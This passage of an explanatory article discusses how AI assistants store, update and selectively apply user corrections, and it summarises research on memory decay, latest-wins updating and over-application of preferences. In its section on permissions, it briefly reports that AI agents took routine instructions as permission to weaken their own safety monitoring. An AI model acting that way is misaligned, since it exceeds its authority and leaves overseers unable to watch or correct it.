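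REVOIR still depends on an LLM's guesses about the user, and it lacks KnowNo's guarantee, though it does take the stakes into account. It also looks only one step ahead, so it can miss the value of a question that leads to a better second question.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) measured how much asking before acting and learning from corrections afterwards each contribute over many tasks. Its agent, PAHF, searches its memory for relevant preferences. If it finds none and the request is ambiguous, it asks one question and stores the answer. Then it acts. If the result is wrong, the user corrects the agent and an LLM updates the memory.

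In their example, a user called Kate asks for a drink. The agent has no record of her preferences, so it asks and learns that she likes Coke. The next day she is sleepy, and the agent brings Coke without asking. She tells it that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. The agent over-applied what it knew because it had an answer in memory, even though that answer was wrong for the situation. The assistant could make the same mistake with Email 3. It has two relevant corrections that conflict, but if it asked only when it had no relevant memory, it would not ask here.

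Liang and colleagues tested four versions of the agent with simulated users, 40 for fetching and placing objects and 20 for online shopping. Each version learned the users' preferences, then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agents learn again and gave them a second test. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed correctly.

| Version | Objects, first test | Objects, after the change | Shopping, first test | Shopping, after the change |
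|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Does both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

Corrections contributed most, and adding questions raised the results by only 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. Questions were more useful early on, when they prevented mistakes that an agent relying only on corrections had to make before it could learn. The table doesn't show this benefit because it covers only the tests after learning. After preferences changed, the agent that relied only on questions did worse on the object tasks than an agent without memory. Once it had stored an answer, it no longer treated the request as ambiguous, so it stopped asking and kept using outdated notes.

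A mathematical argument in the same paper explains why the two kinds of feedback complement each other. Suppose there are *T* tasks, a fraction γ of them are ambiguous, and preferences change *K* times. If the agent asks *k* questions about each ambiguous task, and each question has *m* equally informative answers, the expected number of mistakes grows no faster than:

*K* + γ*T*/*m*ᵏ

Questions reduce the second term, so one perfect yes-or-no question halves the bound on mistakes in ambiguous tasks. Corrections limit the first term to about one mistake per change. But the proof assumes that the agent can learn from a single correction how to act correctly until the next change. Maya's "keep it short" doesn't meet that assumption because it doesn't specify which other emails it covers. An assistant with users like her will make more mistakes than the formula allows.

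### Permissions are not preferences

In the examples so far, a mistake has meant an email in the wrong style. Assistants also need permission for some actions, such as paying refunds or deleting files, and past approvals are weak evidence that they have it.

Suppose Maya's assistant asks whether it may pay a customer a €40 refund, and she says yes. She may be happy with refunds in general, or only with small ones to loyal customers. Her answer could also mean only that she checked this refund and found it in order. "Keep it short" probably reflects a taste she had before she saw the email, but her approval may apply only to this payment. If the assistant treats it as standing permission, it will pay later refunds without her checking them.

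Adding up past results makes an assistant more likely to act without asking, because the total grows with every approval. If Maya has approved 20 small refunds and each has a similarity of 0.3 to a refund of €4,000, paying the large refund scores 20 × 0.3 = 6. But in all 20 cases the assistant asked first and paid after she agreed, so they are precedents for asking rather than strong support for paying without asking.

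Even for refunds of the same size, 20 approvals are weak evidence that Maya would approve the next one. If she refused 14% of such requests, she would still approve 20 in a row about 5% of the time. To rule out a refusal rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, the assistant would need about 3,000 approvals in a row. The cost rule requires this much certainty because a payment to the wrong person can easily be a 500-minute mistake.

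Mistakes have different consequences when Maya restricts the assistant. If she says "ask me before you refund anyone" and the assistant also asks about discounts, it wastes half a minute of her time. If it treats permission to give refunds as permission to give discounts, it may give away money she never agreed to spend. It should therefore read restrictions broadly and permissions narrowly. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

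If an assistant asks every time, a user who sees the same request 50 times a day may start approving it without reading, and then the approvals mean even less. Many coding agents therefore let the user allow a command once or from then on. Maya's assistant could ask whether it may pay refunds of up to €50 to existing customers until the end of the month. If she agrees, she has set the scope herself, and ordinary code can check the amount, the customer and the date before each refund.

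## Keeping the stored corrections up to date

Maya's permission for refunds expires at the end of the month, but most corrections have no end date. After a year, her assistant's case base will contain repeats, exceptions and instructions she no longer wants followed. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, quotes a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, which found that researchers concentrate more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing or discarding it.

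### Merging and deleting cases

Suppose Maya shortens routine updates to long-standing colleagues three times. If the software stores these as three separate cases and its search returns only the top three, the results for email 3 will be three copies of correction A, and correction B won't reach the model. Merging the copies into one record solves this. The record should include the number of corrections and their dates. If a fourth correction has the same words but concerns a supplier, the merged record should list both kinds of recipient, to keep the evidence that Maya's preference isn't limited to colleagues.

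Smyth and Keane worked out which cases a system can safely delete in *Remembering to Forget* (1995). Large case bases slowed down the systems of the time, but careless deletion could leave a system unable to solve some problems. They define two sets:

Coverage(*c*) = the problems that case *c* can solve

Reachability(*t*) = the cases that can solve problem *t*

Smyth and Keane use the stored cases as a sample of future problems, because nobody has a list of them all. A case is pivotal if no other case can solve the problem it came from, so deleting it makes the system less capable. A case is auxiliary if another case covers everything it covers. Support and spanning cases fall between these extremes. Support cases form groups with the same coverage, and spanning cases link areas that other cases cover. Smyth and Keane delete auxiliary cases first, then support cases, then spanning cases,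 and pivotal cases only as a last resort.

Suppose Maya approves a brief version of email 1 and the software stores it as a case. Under the result model of precedent, the approved email settles every case that correction A settles, and more, because it was brief even without an internal recipient, so correction A becomes auxiliary. Correction B is pivotal because it is the only case in which Maya wanted a full email.

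However, deleting correction A would also delete Maya's own words. If she later wanted longer emails to suppliers, the software would withdraw the approved email and have nothing left about colleagues. A few hundred corrections take up almost no space, so archiving redundant cases and leaving them out of the search is safer than deleting them.

Even a case base without redundant cases can become unreliable. Leake and Wilson (1999), in *When Experience Is Wrong*, propose that a system monitor whether similar problems still have similar solutions, and whether new problems still resemble the stored ones. Maya's assistant could check the first by comparing pairs of corrections. Corrections A and B share one of four factors, a similarity of 0.25, so their different outcomes are unsurprising. Correction C, the imagined one in which she lengthened a routine update to another long-standing colleague,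 has a similarity of 1 to correction A but the opposite outcome. If pairs like A and C become more common, either her preferences have changed or the factors leave out something she cares about.

### How errors spread

Bad cases do more damage in a store that also saves the agent's own work. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents that retrieve similar past tasks as examples. One answers clinicians' questions about health records by writing code, one plans a car's path and one identifies attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output, which they call experience-following. This helps when the old output was good, but otherwise the agent repeats the error, and if the software saves the result, the error can carry over to later tasks.

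All three agents began with 100 or 180 examples and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The table shows how often they succeeded under different rules for what to store.

| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that an LLM approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
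| Results that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, minus examples that had often led to poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

The agent that stored everything performed worse than the one that stored nothing new. To confirm that errors in the stored outputs were the cause, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving tasks with the same retrieved examples but replaced the old outputs with correct ones, and performance improved immediately. The agents that stored everything or relied on the LLM's approval kept falling further behind their error-free versions, while the agent with the strict check eventually caught up with its own.

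Deletion also depended on a reliable judge. When the LLM decided which examples had been unhelpful, removing them lowered success on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. Another method removed examples that the agent had rarely retrieved in recent tasks. With the strict check, this shrank the health-records store from 1,012 examples to 302 without hurting accuracy. Deleting rarely used corrections could be dangerous, though. If Maya seldom cancels anything, correction B will be among the least used cases, even though no other case can replace it.

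The strict check stood in for a human reviewer who is never wrong. A correction from Maya is closer to that kind of review than her silence is, because a correction shows that she looked at the result. If the assistant sends a curt cancellation that she never reads and saves it as a successful example, its next cancellation will probably be curt too.

Errors can also survive in the rules that an agent derives from its work. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which a faulty rule influences what the agent does, the agent's software records those actions, and an LLM later reads the record and writes the same rule again. Deleting the rule doesn't break the cycle, because the recorded actions remain.

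Their alternative, Anti-Persistence, stores only what happened and how it turned out. For each new task, the agent either uses the old records directly or has an LLM write guidance from them, which it discards afterwards. The researchers tested it with three models on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments in simulated text environments. After ten rounds of learning, average success on unseen tasks was 59.9% for Anti-Persistence, 53.5% for agents that just retrieved old records, 49.0% for agents that stored derived rules and summaries, and 49.3% for agents that stored both.

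Anti-Persistence also learns when to write guidance, which could explain part of its lead. A second comparison varied only what happened to the guidance after use.

| Model and task | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

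Stored guidance hurt performance most for the weaker model on household tasks, where a basic agent without memory succeeded 29.3% of the time. The evidence for the full cycle is less direct. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later rules, which fit their explanation but don't prove that one faulty rule caused the next.

These results seem to contradict Vahdat and Vaezipoor, whose agents did much better with compiled rules than with raw conversation. But those rules came mostly from a user's corrections, while the agents in *More Memory, Worse Agents* drew lessons from their own actions, including mistaken ones. An assistant can benefit from both findings by rewriting a compiled rule whenever the corrections behind it change. It should also record which rule it followed when writing each email. If "be brief whenever the matter is routine" turns out to be wrong, the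 assistant can then find the emails written under that rule and stop using them as examples.

*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measured the effect of stopping this cleanup halfway. In 462 test questions, someone had corrected a stored fact, but a conclusion based on the old fact was still in memory. Agents answered 90.7% of these questions correctly, compared with 99.6% when the outdated conclusion was removed. The longer an error went unnoticed, the more conclusions the agents built on it, and the less it helped to correct only the original fact.

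### When the latest correction should win

The simplest way to handle a conflict is to let the newest instruction replace the older one, which works much better than keeping both. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks in which the right choice of tool suddenly reversed. After the reversal, programs with an append-only memory, which keeps every record active, succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for those with no memory and 95.0% for those using TEPA's method. Results were nearly the same when the programs worked with real files.

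TEPA gives each record a key, which identifies what it is about, and a value, such as the tool that worked. It counts *s* later observations that agree with the record and *f* that conflict with it, and estimates the record's reliability as:

*q* = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

It withdraws the record if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the recent success rate is below 0.34 and at least three outcomes are available. Withdrawn records go into an archive and can become active again.

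Zhou and colleagues also explain when an outdated memory is worse than none. Suppose the agent retrieves an outdated record with probability ξ and then follows it with probability η, while valid records raise its success rate by *b*. Memory does more harm than good if ξη > *b*. For example, if ξ = 0.8 and η = 0.5, the valid records would have to raise the success rate by 40 percentage points to make up for the outdated one.

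The latest-wins rule also scored only 21.0% in the tool test, but the setup put it at a disadvantage. It saved only successful attempts, so after the reversal it kept the old tool until another one happened to work. Maya's assistant has an easier task because she usually tells it what she wants instead. In a test that used an LLM and presented new facts as direct statements, TEPA and latest-wins both scored 89.0%, compared with 58.3% for append-only memory. The tool tests used fixed programs instead of LLMs, so they show what outdated records can do but not how often a real assistant would follow one.

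Results were less encouraging in a separate test where user preferences changed. After the preferences reversed, append-only memory scored 13.8%, no memory 83.7% and an extended version of TEPA 87.2%. The extended version avoided append-only memory's very low score by withdrawing old preferences, but over the whole test it scored only 0.2 percentage points higher than no memory.

A more basic problem with latest-wins is that it can discard a correction Maya still means. If the software files corrections A and B under the key "email length", B replaces A, and the assistant writes a full version of the next routine update to a colleague, which is what Maya objected to the first time. If she had made the corrections in the opposite order, the assistant would send curt cancellations to customers. Yet the two corrections are consistent under Horty's model of precedent.

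More specific keys help, such as "routine updates to colleagues" and "bad news for customers". But email 3 gives bad news to a colleague, so the software has to decide which key applies, and it can't do that by checking which correction is newer. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes a more serious case of this mistake, in which a system filed a permanent allergy under a person's current state of health and then overwrote it when the person caught a cold.

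### Changed mind, different context or mistaken record

So before replacing anything, the assistant has to work out why two corrections disagree. Corrections A and C are a good test.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What to do with correction A |
|---|---|---|
| Maya changed her mind | She says "from now on", or wants longer emails in every similar case after some date | Mark it as replaced and move it to the archive |
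| The context differs | She still accepts short updates to other colleagues, or names a feature that only one email has | Keep it and record an exception |
| The record is mistaken | Her original words don't support it, or someone else gave the instruction | Withdraw it, along with any rules derived from it |

The assistant should check for a mistaken record first, because the other comparisons are useless if one of the corrections never happened as stored. Such records can be common. In an experiment in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, the memory system LangMem recorded a standing preference in 79% of cases when the user implicitly accepted an assistant's suggestion and in 77% when the user hadn't taken it up at all. If Maya later contradicts a record of a suggestion she never took up, she is disagreeing with the assistant's idea, and the software should not conclude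 that she changed her mind. TellOnce stores exact quotations with its rules, which makes it easy to check whether a record is mistaken.

Next, the assistant can look for a difference in context, but any two emails differ in some way, so it will always find one. Suppose Maya has wanted three similar emails brief and three full, and the software has recorded 20 yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with her choice. If each feature is equally likely to be present or absent, it has a 1 in 32 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 47%. An exception is therefore more credible if it rests on something Maya mentioned, or on a reason that makes sense for the task, such as a colleague's retirement.

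The order of the emails is better evidence of a change over time. If her choices depended on a hidden difference in context, and the contexts arrived in random order, three brief emails would come before three full ones only 1 time in 20. That order suggests that she changed her mind, while a mixed order suggests a difference in context. The order of corrections A and C alone is not evidence either way, because two conflicting corrections can't come in a mixed order.

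At that stage, the assistant should usually ask something like "Do you want longer updates for everyone now, or only for Daniel?" If it can't ask yet, it can make an exception for Daniel and keep following correction A with other colleagues.

If Maya explicitly withdraws a correction, for example by saying "forget what I said about short updates", the assistant should stop using it immediately, without such an investigation. TEPA's reliability formula would be far too slow. If four observations supported a record, it would take 11 conflicting ones to bring *q* below 0.3. The check on recent outcomes is faster, but even with a window of three, it could take two conflicting observations.

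The software must also change only the right records. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method that retrieves the five stored facts nearest to each new statement and has a model keep, rewrite or delete each one. For 13.3% of the facts tested, the search afterwards returned no version, because the model had deleted facts about people or things that the new statement didn't concern. In *Ground Truth First*, the software instead marks old records as replaced and links them to the new ones. Two versions of this system correctly answered 120 and 121 of 123 questions about updated information. Keeping the old records also lets the software undo a replacement if it guessed wrong about why two corrections disagreed.

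### Changes that the user never states

Users' preferences often change without a new correction. *HORIZONBENCH* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice such a change when a user mentions a life event. In one example, a user who likes exploring questions through Socratic discussion starts to prefer direct advice after becoming a CEO. She mentions the new job but never the new preference. The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations. For each question, the model chooses which of five responses best fits the user's current preferences.

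Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models, at 52.8%, and most scored no better than the 20% expected from guessing. When models got a changed preference wrong, they chose the old preference more than a third of the time, whereas picking randomly among the four wrong answers would give a quarter. So they had often found the relevant preference but hadn't updated it.

The low scores partly reflect how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They kept only questions that five models all got wrong without the conversation history, which removed those that common sense answers correctly. The simulated changes can also be arbitrary. In another example, a restaurant owner who likes advice as stories starts to prefer step-by-step plans after announcing that she will run for city council, though a real candidate might well still like stories.

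A newer experiment included human participants, so it offers better evidence that the changes could be inferred. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), an AI-written summary of a December 2026 research paper, reports that nine models scored 2.2% to 13.3% on changes implied by events, while people scored 93.3%. When users stated the change outright, the models were almost always right. Neither long conversations nor a lack of reasoning time explained the failures. Some models correctly worked out in their written reasoning what an event meant for the user, but they were no more likely to act on it than models that hadn't.

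Presenting the task as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, but models then began to override preferences that users had stated explicitly. This matters for Maya's corrections, which are also explicit. If she mentions that she has a new manager, her assistant shouldn't silently conclude that she now wants longer updates. It could instead ask her the next time correction A comes up.

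Sometimes an event changes the facts while the preference stays the same. If Maya's colleague leaves to work for a customer, correction A may still describe how she writes to colleagues, but he is no longer one of them. The assistant needs to update its record of him and leave the correction alone. *STALE* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of inference, in which a new observation invalidates an older memory without mentioning it.

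An outdated instruction can also go unnoticed because it hides what the user is missing. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling a research tool to return only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material in the field later appeared as preprints and company reports, which the tool filtered out for months without showing an error. Illingworth noticed only because colleagues kept sending papers that the tool should have found. The same could happen with corrections that tell an assistant to leave something out. The software could occasionally ask the user to review these corrections, with an example of what it has left out.

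### Keeping a belief about the user

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats memory as a belief about what the user wants now, which new evidence can strengthen, limit or overturn. Each record has four fields: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, its scope, and its status. The status is "active", "superseded" if a newer preference has replaced the claim, or "retracted" if the user asked the assistant to stop using it. A retracted claim may still be true. For example, a user may like spicy food but not want the assistant to choose restaurants on that basis.

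After correction C, Maya's records might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants brief updates | Correction A | Routine matters, colleagues except Daniel | Active |
| Wants full explanations | Correction B | Bad news | Active |
| Wants longer updates | Correction C | Daniel, possibly all colleagues | Active |

Lu and colleagues describe the ideal way to revise a belief with a formula. If *z*ₜ is what the user wants at time *t*, *o*ₜ is the latest observation and *b*ₜ is the belief after it, then:

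*b*ₜ(*z*ₜ) ∝ p(*o*ₜ | *z*ₜ) × Σ p(*z*ₜ | *z*ₜ₋₁) *b*ₜ₋₁(*z*ₜ₋₁)

This version replaces the original's integral with a sum over the user's possible earlier preferences. The sum allows for the chance that the user has changed their mind since the last observation. The first factor then weights each possible preference by how well it explains the new observation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant is 95% sure that Maya generally wants brief updates to colleagues, and that her preference has a 2% chance of changing between observations. Just before correction C, the probability that she wants full updates is 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.8%. There is an 80% chance that she would lengthen a brief update if she wants full ones, and a 5% chance if she generally wants brief ones, to allow for special cases. After correction C, the probability that she wants full updates rises to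 54%, and after a second correction of the same kind it reaches 95%. Latest-wins would put it at 100% after the first. If Maya had said "from now on, write full updates", the assistant could be nearly certain at once, because she would hardly say that about a special case.

HabitusMem trains a small language model to read the user's history and the current request and write the relevant records in plain text for the agent, without calculating these probabilities. The model writes them again from the original conversations whenever the history or request changes. As in Anti-Persistence, a mistake in one set of records therefore doesn't automatically carry over to the next.

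The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions about users' preferences and on tasks such as ordering deliveries and booking travel. The table gives the results with Qwen3.5-397B as the agent. The last column is the share of tasks the agent completed in all four attempts.

| Memory | Questions answered correctly | Tasks completed every time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 1.8% |
| Mem0 | 47.0% | 6.4% |
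| A-MEM, a system that links related notes | 48.9% | 10.0% |
| HabitusMem without evidence, scope and status | 52.4% | 17.3% |
| HabitusMem | 53.7% | 13.1% |
| The history itself | 56.9% | 13.0% |

HabitusMem beat the other memory systems, but the extra fields added only 1.3 percentage points on the questions, and the version without them completed more tasks in all four attempts. Most of the advantage on the questions came from training the model to select what mattered for the current request. Without the request, accuracy fell to about 40%.

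Labels for scope and status may still be useful for corrections despite these results. The tests didn't include writing emails or a comparison with a plain latest-wins rule. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that HabitusMem still makes mistakes with retracted preferences, the ones a user has most clearly asked the assistant to stop using.

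## Testing whether corrections are applied where they fit

A developer can test whether Maya's assistant has stored correction A and can follow it by asking for the same update again and checking that the new version is short. This test doesn't show how the assistant will write to a supplier, or to a colleague whose meeting has been cancelled.

### What a sound test needs

The test emails should concern people and subjects that the corrections don't mention, or the assistant can pass by repeating an old answer. In *COUNTERMEM*, an agent with stored corrections scored 67.4 on tasks in the original environment and 52.6 in a new one, so a test in the original environment alone would have overstated how useful the corrections were. The assistant also shouldn't learn from the test, which is why Zhou and colleagues froze the memory beforehand.

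Some test situations have to fall outside the correction's scope, and they should closely resemble the ones inside it. If every in-scope email went to a colleague and every out-of-scope email went to a customer, an assistant could pass just by checking the recipient. Pairs that share a request but differ in one relevant circumstance make a better test. *COUNTERMEM* includes such look-alike tasks, such as the database query about age described earlier. Its method reduced harmful use of memory on these tasks from 27.6% to 11.8%. Harmful use rose to 34.2% in a further experiment, which supports storing explicit conditions with each correction.

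The test also needs a baseline without memory to show what a model does by default. Most models would explain a cancelled order at some length without any correction from Maya. *After the Fix* (2026) makes a related comparison by having an agent do a new task once with corrected experience and once with uncorrected experience. The difference between the two runs shows what the correction contributed.

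Finally, the two kinds of error need separate scores:

Under-application rate = in-scope situations where the agent didn't follow the correction / all in-scope situations

Over-application rate = out-of-scope situations where the agent followed it / all out-of-scope situations

Selectivity = 1 − under-application rate − over-application rate

If a test measures only adherence, the corrections apply in every situation it includes, so an agent that follows every correction everywhere gets a perfect score. Such tests are common. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) examined four earlier benchmarks of personal memory and found that in all of them, the stored information was supposed to determine the answer.

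### A small test for Maya's assistant

Suppose the developer writes 100 requests like "Write to Ms Okafor about order 417" and pairs each with two situations, one where the order will ship on Friday as planned and one where it is cancelled. Before the assistant writes anything, Maya says which length she wants in each situation, and the developer keeps only the pairs where she wants a brief email in one and a full one in the other. The assistant then writes all 200 emails twice, once with her corrections and once without. The results below are invented.

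| Result | Without corrections | With corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Brief emails where Maya wants brief ones | 45 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Brief emails where Maya wants full ones | 5 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Selectivity | 40 points | 45 points |
| Pairs with both emails right | 42 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The assistant had mostly just learned to write shorter emails. It became curt in 35 more emails that should have been full, and its selectivity hardly changed. A test of adherence would miss this because it would include only the top row, which shows an improvement from 45% to 85%.

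The number of pairs with both emails right is worth reporting separately, because the other rows don't determine it. With the corrections, the assistant got 85 of the in-scope emails and 60 of the out-of-scope emails right. Depending on how these overlap, it could have got both right in 45 to 60 pairs.

Even the improvement from 42 to 50 pairs might be luck. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is about:

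1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 100, the 95% margin of error is 9.8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Comparing the two versions pair by pair makes better use of the data. Suppose the assistant got 20 pairs right only with the corrections and 12 only without them. If the corrections made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 22% of the time.

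Judging 200 situations is a lot of work for Maya, but using only 25 pairs would increase the margin of error to about 20 percentage points. A developer could collect pairs from many users, but the result would describe the average user. Pairs that test the same correction also aren't fully independent, so 100 pairs about "keep it short" are good evidence about that correction but weak evidence about how the assistant handles corrections in general.

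### One preference, two situations

PairPref, the source of the coffee example, uses this paired design on a much larger scale. Lu and colleagues assembled 1,227 pairs around 45 preferences about things like food, films and daily routines. Each pair has the same stored preference and request but two different situations. For example, a user who wants food hot enough to numb the mouth asks "What should I order?" In one situation, the user is eating alone. In the other, the user is sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce, so the user's taste for spicy food is no longer a good guide to what to order.

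Each model took two tests on the pairs. In the choice test, it picked one of four replies: one that followed the preference, one that departed from it and acknowledged this, one that departed from it without comment, and one about something else. In the writing test, it wrote its own answer after also receiving 15 other memories and an instruction to use memories when relevant without forcing them into the answer. A pair counted as a success only if the model used the preference where it fitted, set it aside where it didn't, and addressed the request both times.

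| Model | Choice: used preference where it fitted | Choice: used it where it didn't fit | Choice: both right | Writing: both right | Writing: used preference both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.0% | 18.3% | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.1% | 18.4% | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2% | 14.7% | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
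| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.4% | 23.0% | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 71.6% | 20.3% | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1% | 57.4% | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Most models could usually pick suitable replies, but when they wrote their own, they nearly always followed the preference in both situations. Even among pairs where a model had chosen correctly both times, it followed the preference in both written answers in 71.8% to 92.2% of pairs. In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 chose the ordinary drip coffee from the four replies, but in its own answer it suggested walking 35 to 40 minutes to another shop.

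The writing scores leave out pairs in which either answer hedged, as in "order X if you're alone, Y if you have company". This removed 6% to 18% of the pairs, depending on the model. It makes the scores easier to interpret, but it also excludes answers that some users would be happy with.

As a baseline for the choice scores, Lu and colleagues ran five models without memory. The models picked the preference-following reply in 30% to 40% of the situations where it fitted and under 3% of those where it didn't, so the situations and replies alone produced a selectivity of 28 to 37 points. Memory raised this to 54 to 58 points, so it contributed less than half of the final selectivity. It also made Gemini 3.5 Flash pick the preference-following reply in 22.9% of the situations where it didn't fit, up from 2.4%.

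Reducing the list from 16 memories to five changed success in the choice test by between −2.0 and +4.6 points, so irrelevant memories don't explain the problem. A relevance filter wouldn't help, because the preference is on topic both where it fits and where it doesn't. When Lu and colleagues gave a classifier the preference and the request without the situation, it recommended using the preference in 99.4% of pairs. A second classifier, which was also given the situation, rated the preference relevant to both situations in 98.6% of pairs. But when this classifier had to rate separately whether the preference should apply, its output was yes in 87.9% of the situations where the preference fitted and 25.2% of those where it didn't. This selectivity of 62.7 points is close to the best model's 64.9 in the choice test.

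An assistant could therefore decide which corrections apply before it starts writing, and leave the others out of the input. Lu and colleagues propose testing a separate decision like this but haven't done so.

They also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models that a preference can be true without being applicable. In the choice test, Claude Opus 5 then used the preference in only 3.6% of the situations where it didn't apply, but its use where the preference did apply also fell, from 76.4% to 67.6%. Its selectivity went from 64.9 to 64.0 points, so it had become more cautious without getting better at telling the situations apart. Grok 4.6's selectivity rose from 17.7 to about 31 points.

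Results in the writing test, available for five models, were mixed.

| Model | Both right, default prompt | Both right, stricter prompt | Used preference both times, default | Used preference both times, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 17.9% | 26.8% | 71.0% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.3% | 20.8% | 75.1% | 72.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.7% | 10.3% | 90.8% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13.5% | 11.9% | 81.3% | 84.6% |
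| Kimi K3 | 10.6% | 9.5% | 83.6% | 85.5% |

Lu and colleagues suggest several explanations for the gap between choosing and writing, but tested none of them. A model may treat any true preference on the right topic as a reason to use it. The preference also states what to recommend, whereas the model has to infer the constraint from details like a wristband that is low on credit. Once a model tries to satisfy the preference, more reasoning may just produce workarounds, such as the walk to another coffee shop. Finally, the model can see an acceptable answer that ignores the preference in the choice test, but has to think of one in the writing test. If this last explanation is right, it might help to have the model draft one email that follows the correction and one that doesn't, then choose between them.

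There are reasons not to take the exact figures literally. GPT-5.5 wrote the pairs, and the main human check covered only 200 of them, including 107 in which the researchers had already revised situations. For 16 of the revised pairs, both annotators thought the preference fitted the situation where it wasn't meant to apply and didn't fit the one where it was. They agreed with the original labels for all 93 unrevised pairs. Both accepted the preference-following reply in only 78.5% of the situations where it was meant to be right, so even a careful person might score well below 100% in the choice test. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged all the written answers and nobody checked them by hand, so the scores of 3.6% to 18.3% depend on a judge of unknown accuracy.

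### Jokes in a loan application

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested style preferences, which are closer to Maya's. Each of its ten user profiles had about 152 facts and preferences, including five preferences about how to write, such as using a humorous tone, adding emojis or calling the user "Rambo". The models then wrote messages in 39 formal contexts, such as asking a bank for a loan or explaining a tax discrepancy to the authorities. On average, 1.7 of the five preferences suited the message. For example, bold text might be fine in a letter to a tax agent, but jokes would not be.

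Misapplication, called over-application here, ranged from 38.5% to 86.5% across ten models. In one example, a loan application began "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Every model could list all five preferences when asked, so forgetting wasn't the problem. Both scores are necessary to judge a model. Mistral 7B had the lowest misapplication rate, but it also applied only 49.8% of the preferences that did fit. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest and applied 88.7% of the fitting ones, so it followed nearly every preference regardless of the recipient.

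Yoon and colleagues also compared versions of two models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning increased both appropriate use and misapplication of preferences. In one example, the model treated the preferences as a checklist and marked the sarcastic tone and the school-newsletter format as requirements it had met.

Adding two sentences to the prompt made a big difference. They were instructions to include only preferences appropriate for the task and to suppress any that would violate the task's norms.

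| Model | Misapplied, default prompt | Misapplied, selective prompt | Applied where appropriate, default | Applied where appropriate, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

Unlike most models in PairPref's choice test, these models became much less likely to misapply preferences but only slightly less likely to use them appropriately. Reasoning also became an advantage with the selective prompt. The reasoning version of Qwen3 235B misapplied preferences less often and used them appropriately more often than the version without reasoning.

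Misapplied preferences can also make messages less effective. A judge model rated each message from 1 to 5 on how well it achieved its purpose. Gemini 3 Pro's messages averaged 4.86 without the preferences in memory and 3.75 with them. Ratings of GPT-5.2's messages hardly changed.

### Why the prompt worked better there

The default prompts probably explain part of the difference. In BenchPreS, the default prompt included the instruction that memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed", which encourages a model to use them all. PairPref's default prompt already included an instruction to use memories only when relevant, so a stricter prompt had less misuse left to prevent. But the prompts can't fully explain the difference, because when Lu and colleagues removed their relevance instruction, misuse in the choice test rose by no more than about three points.

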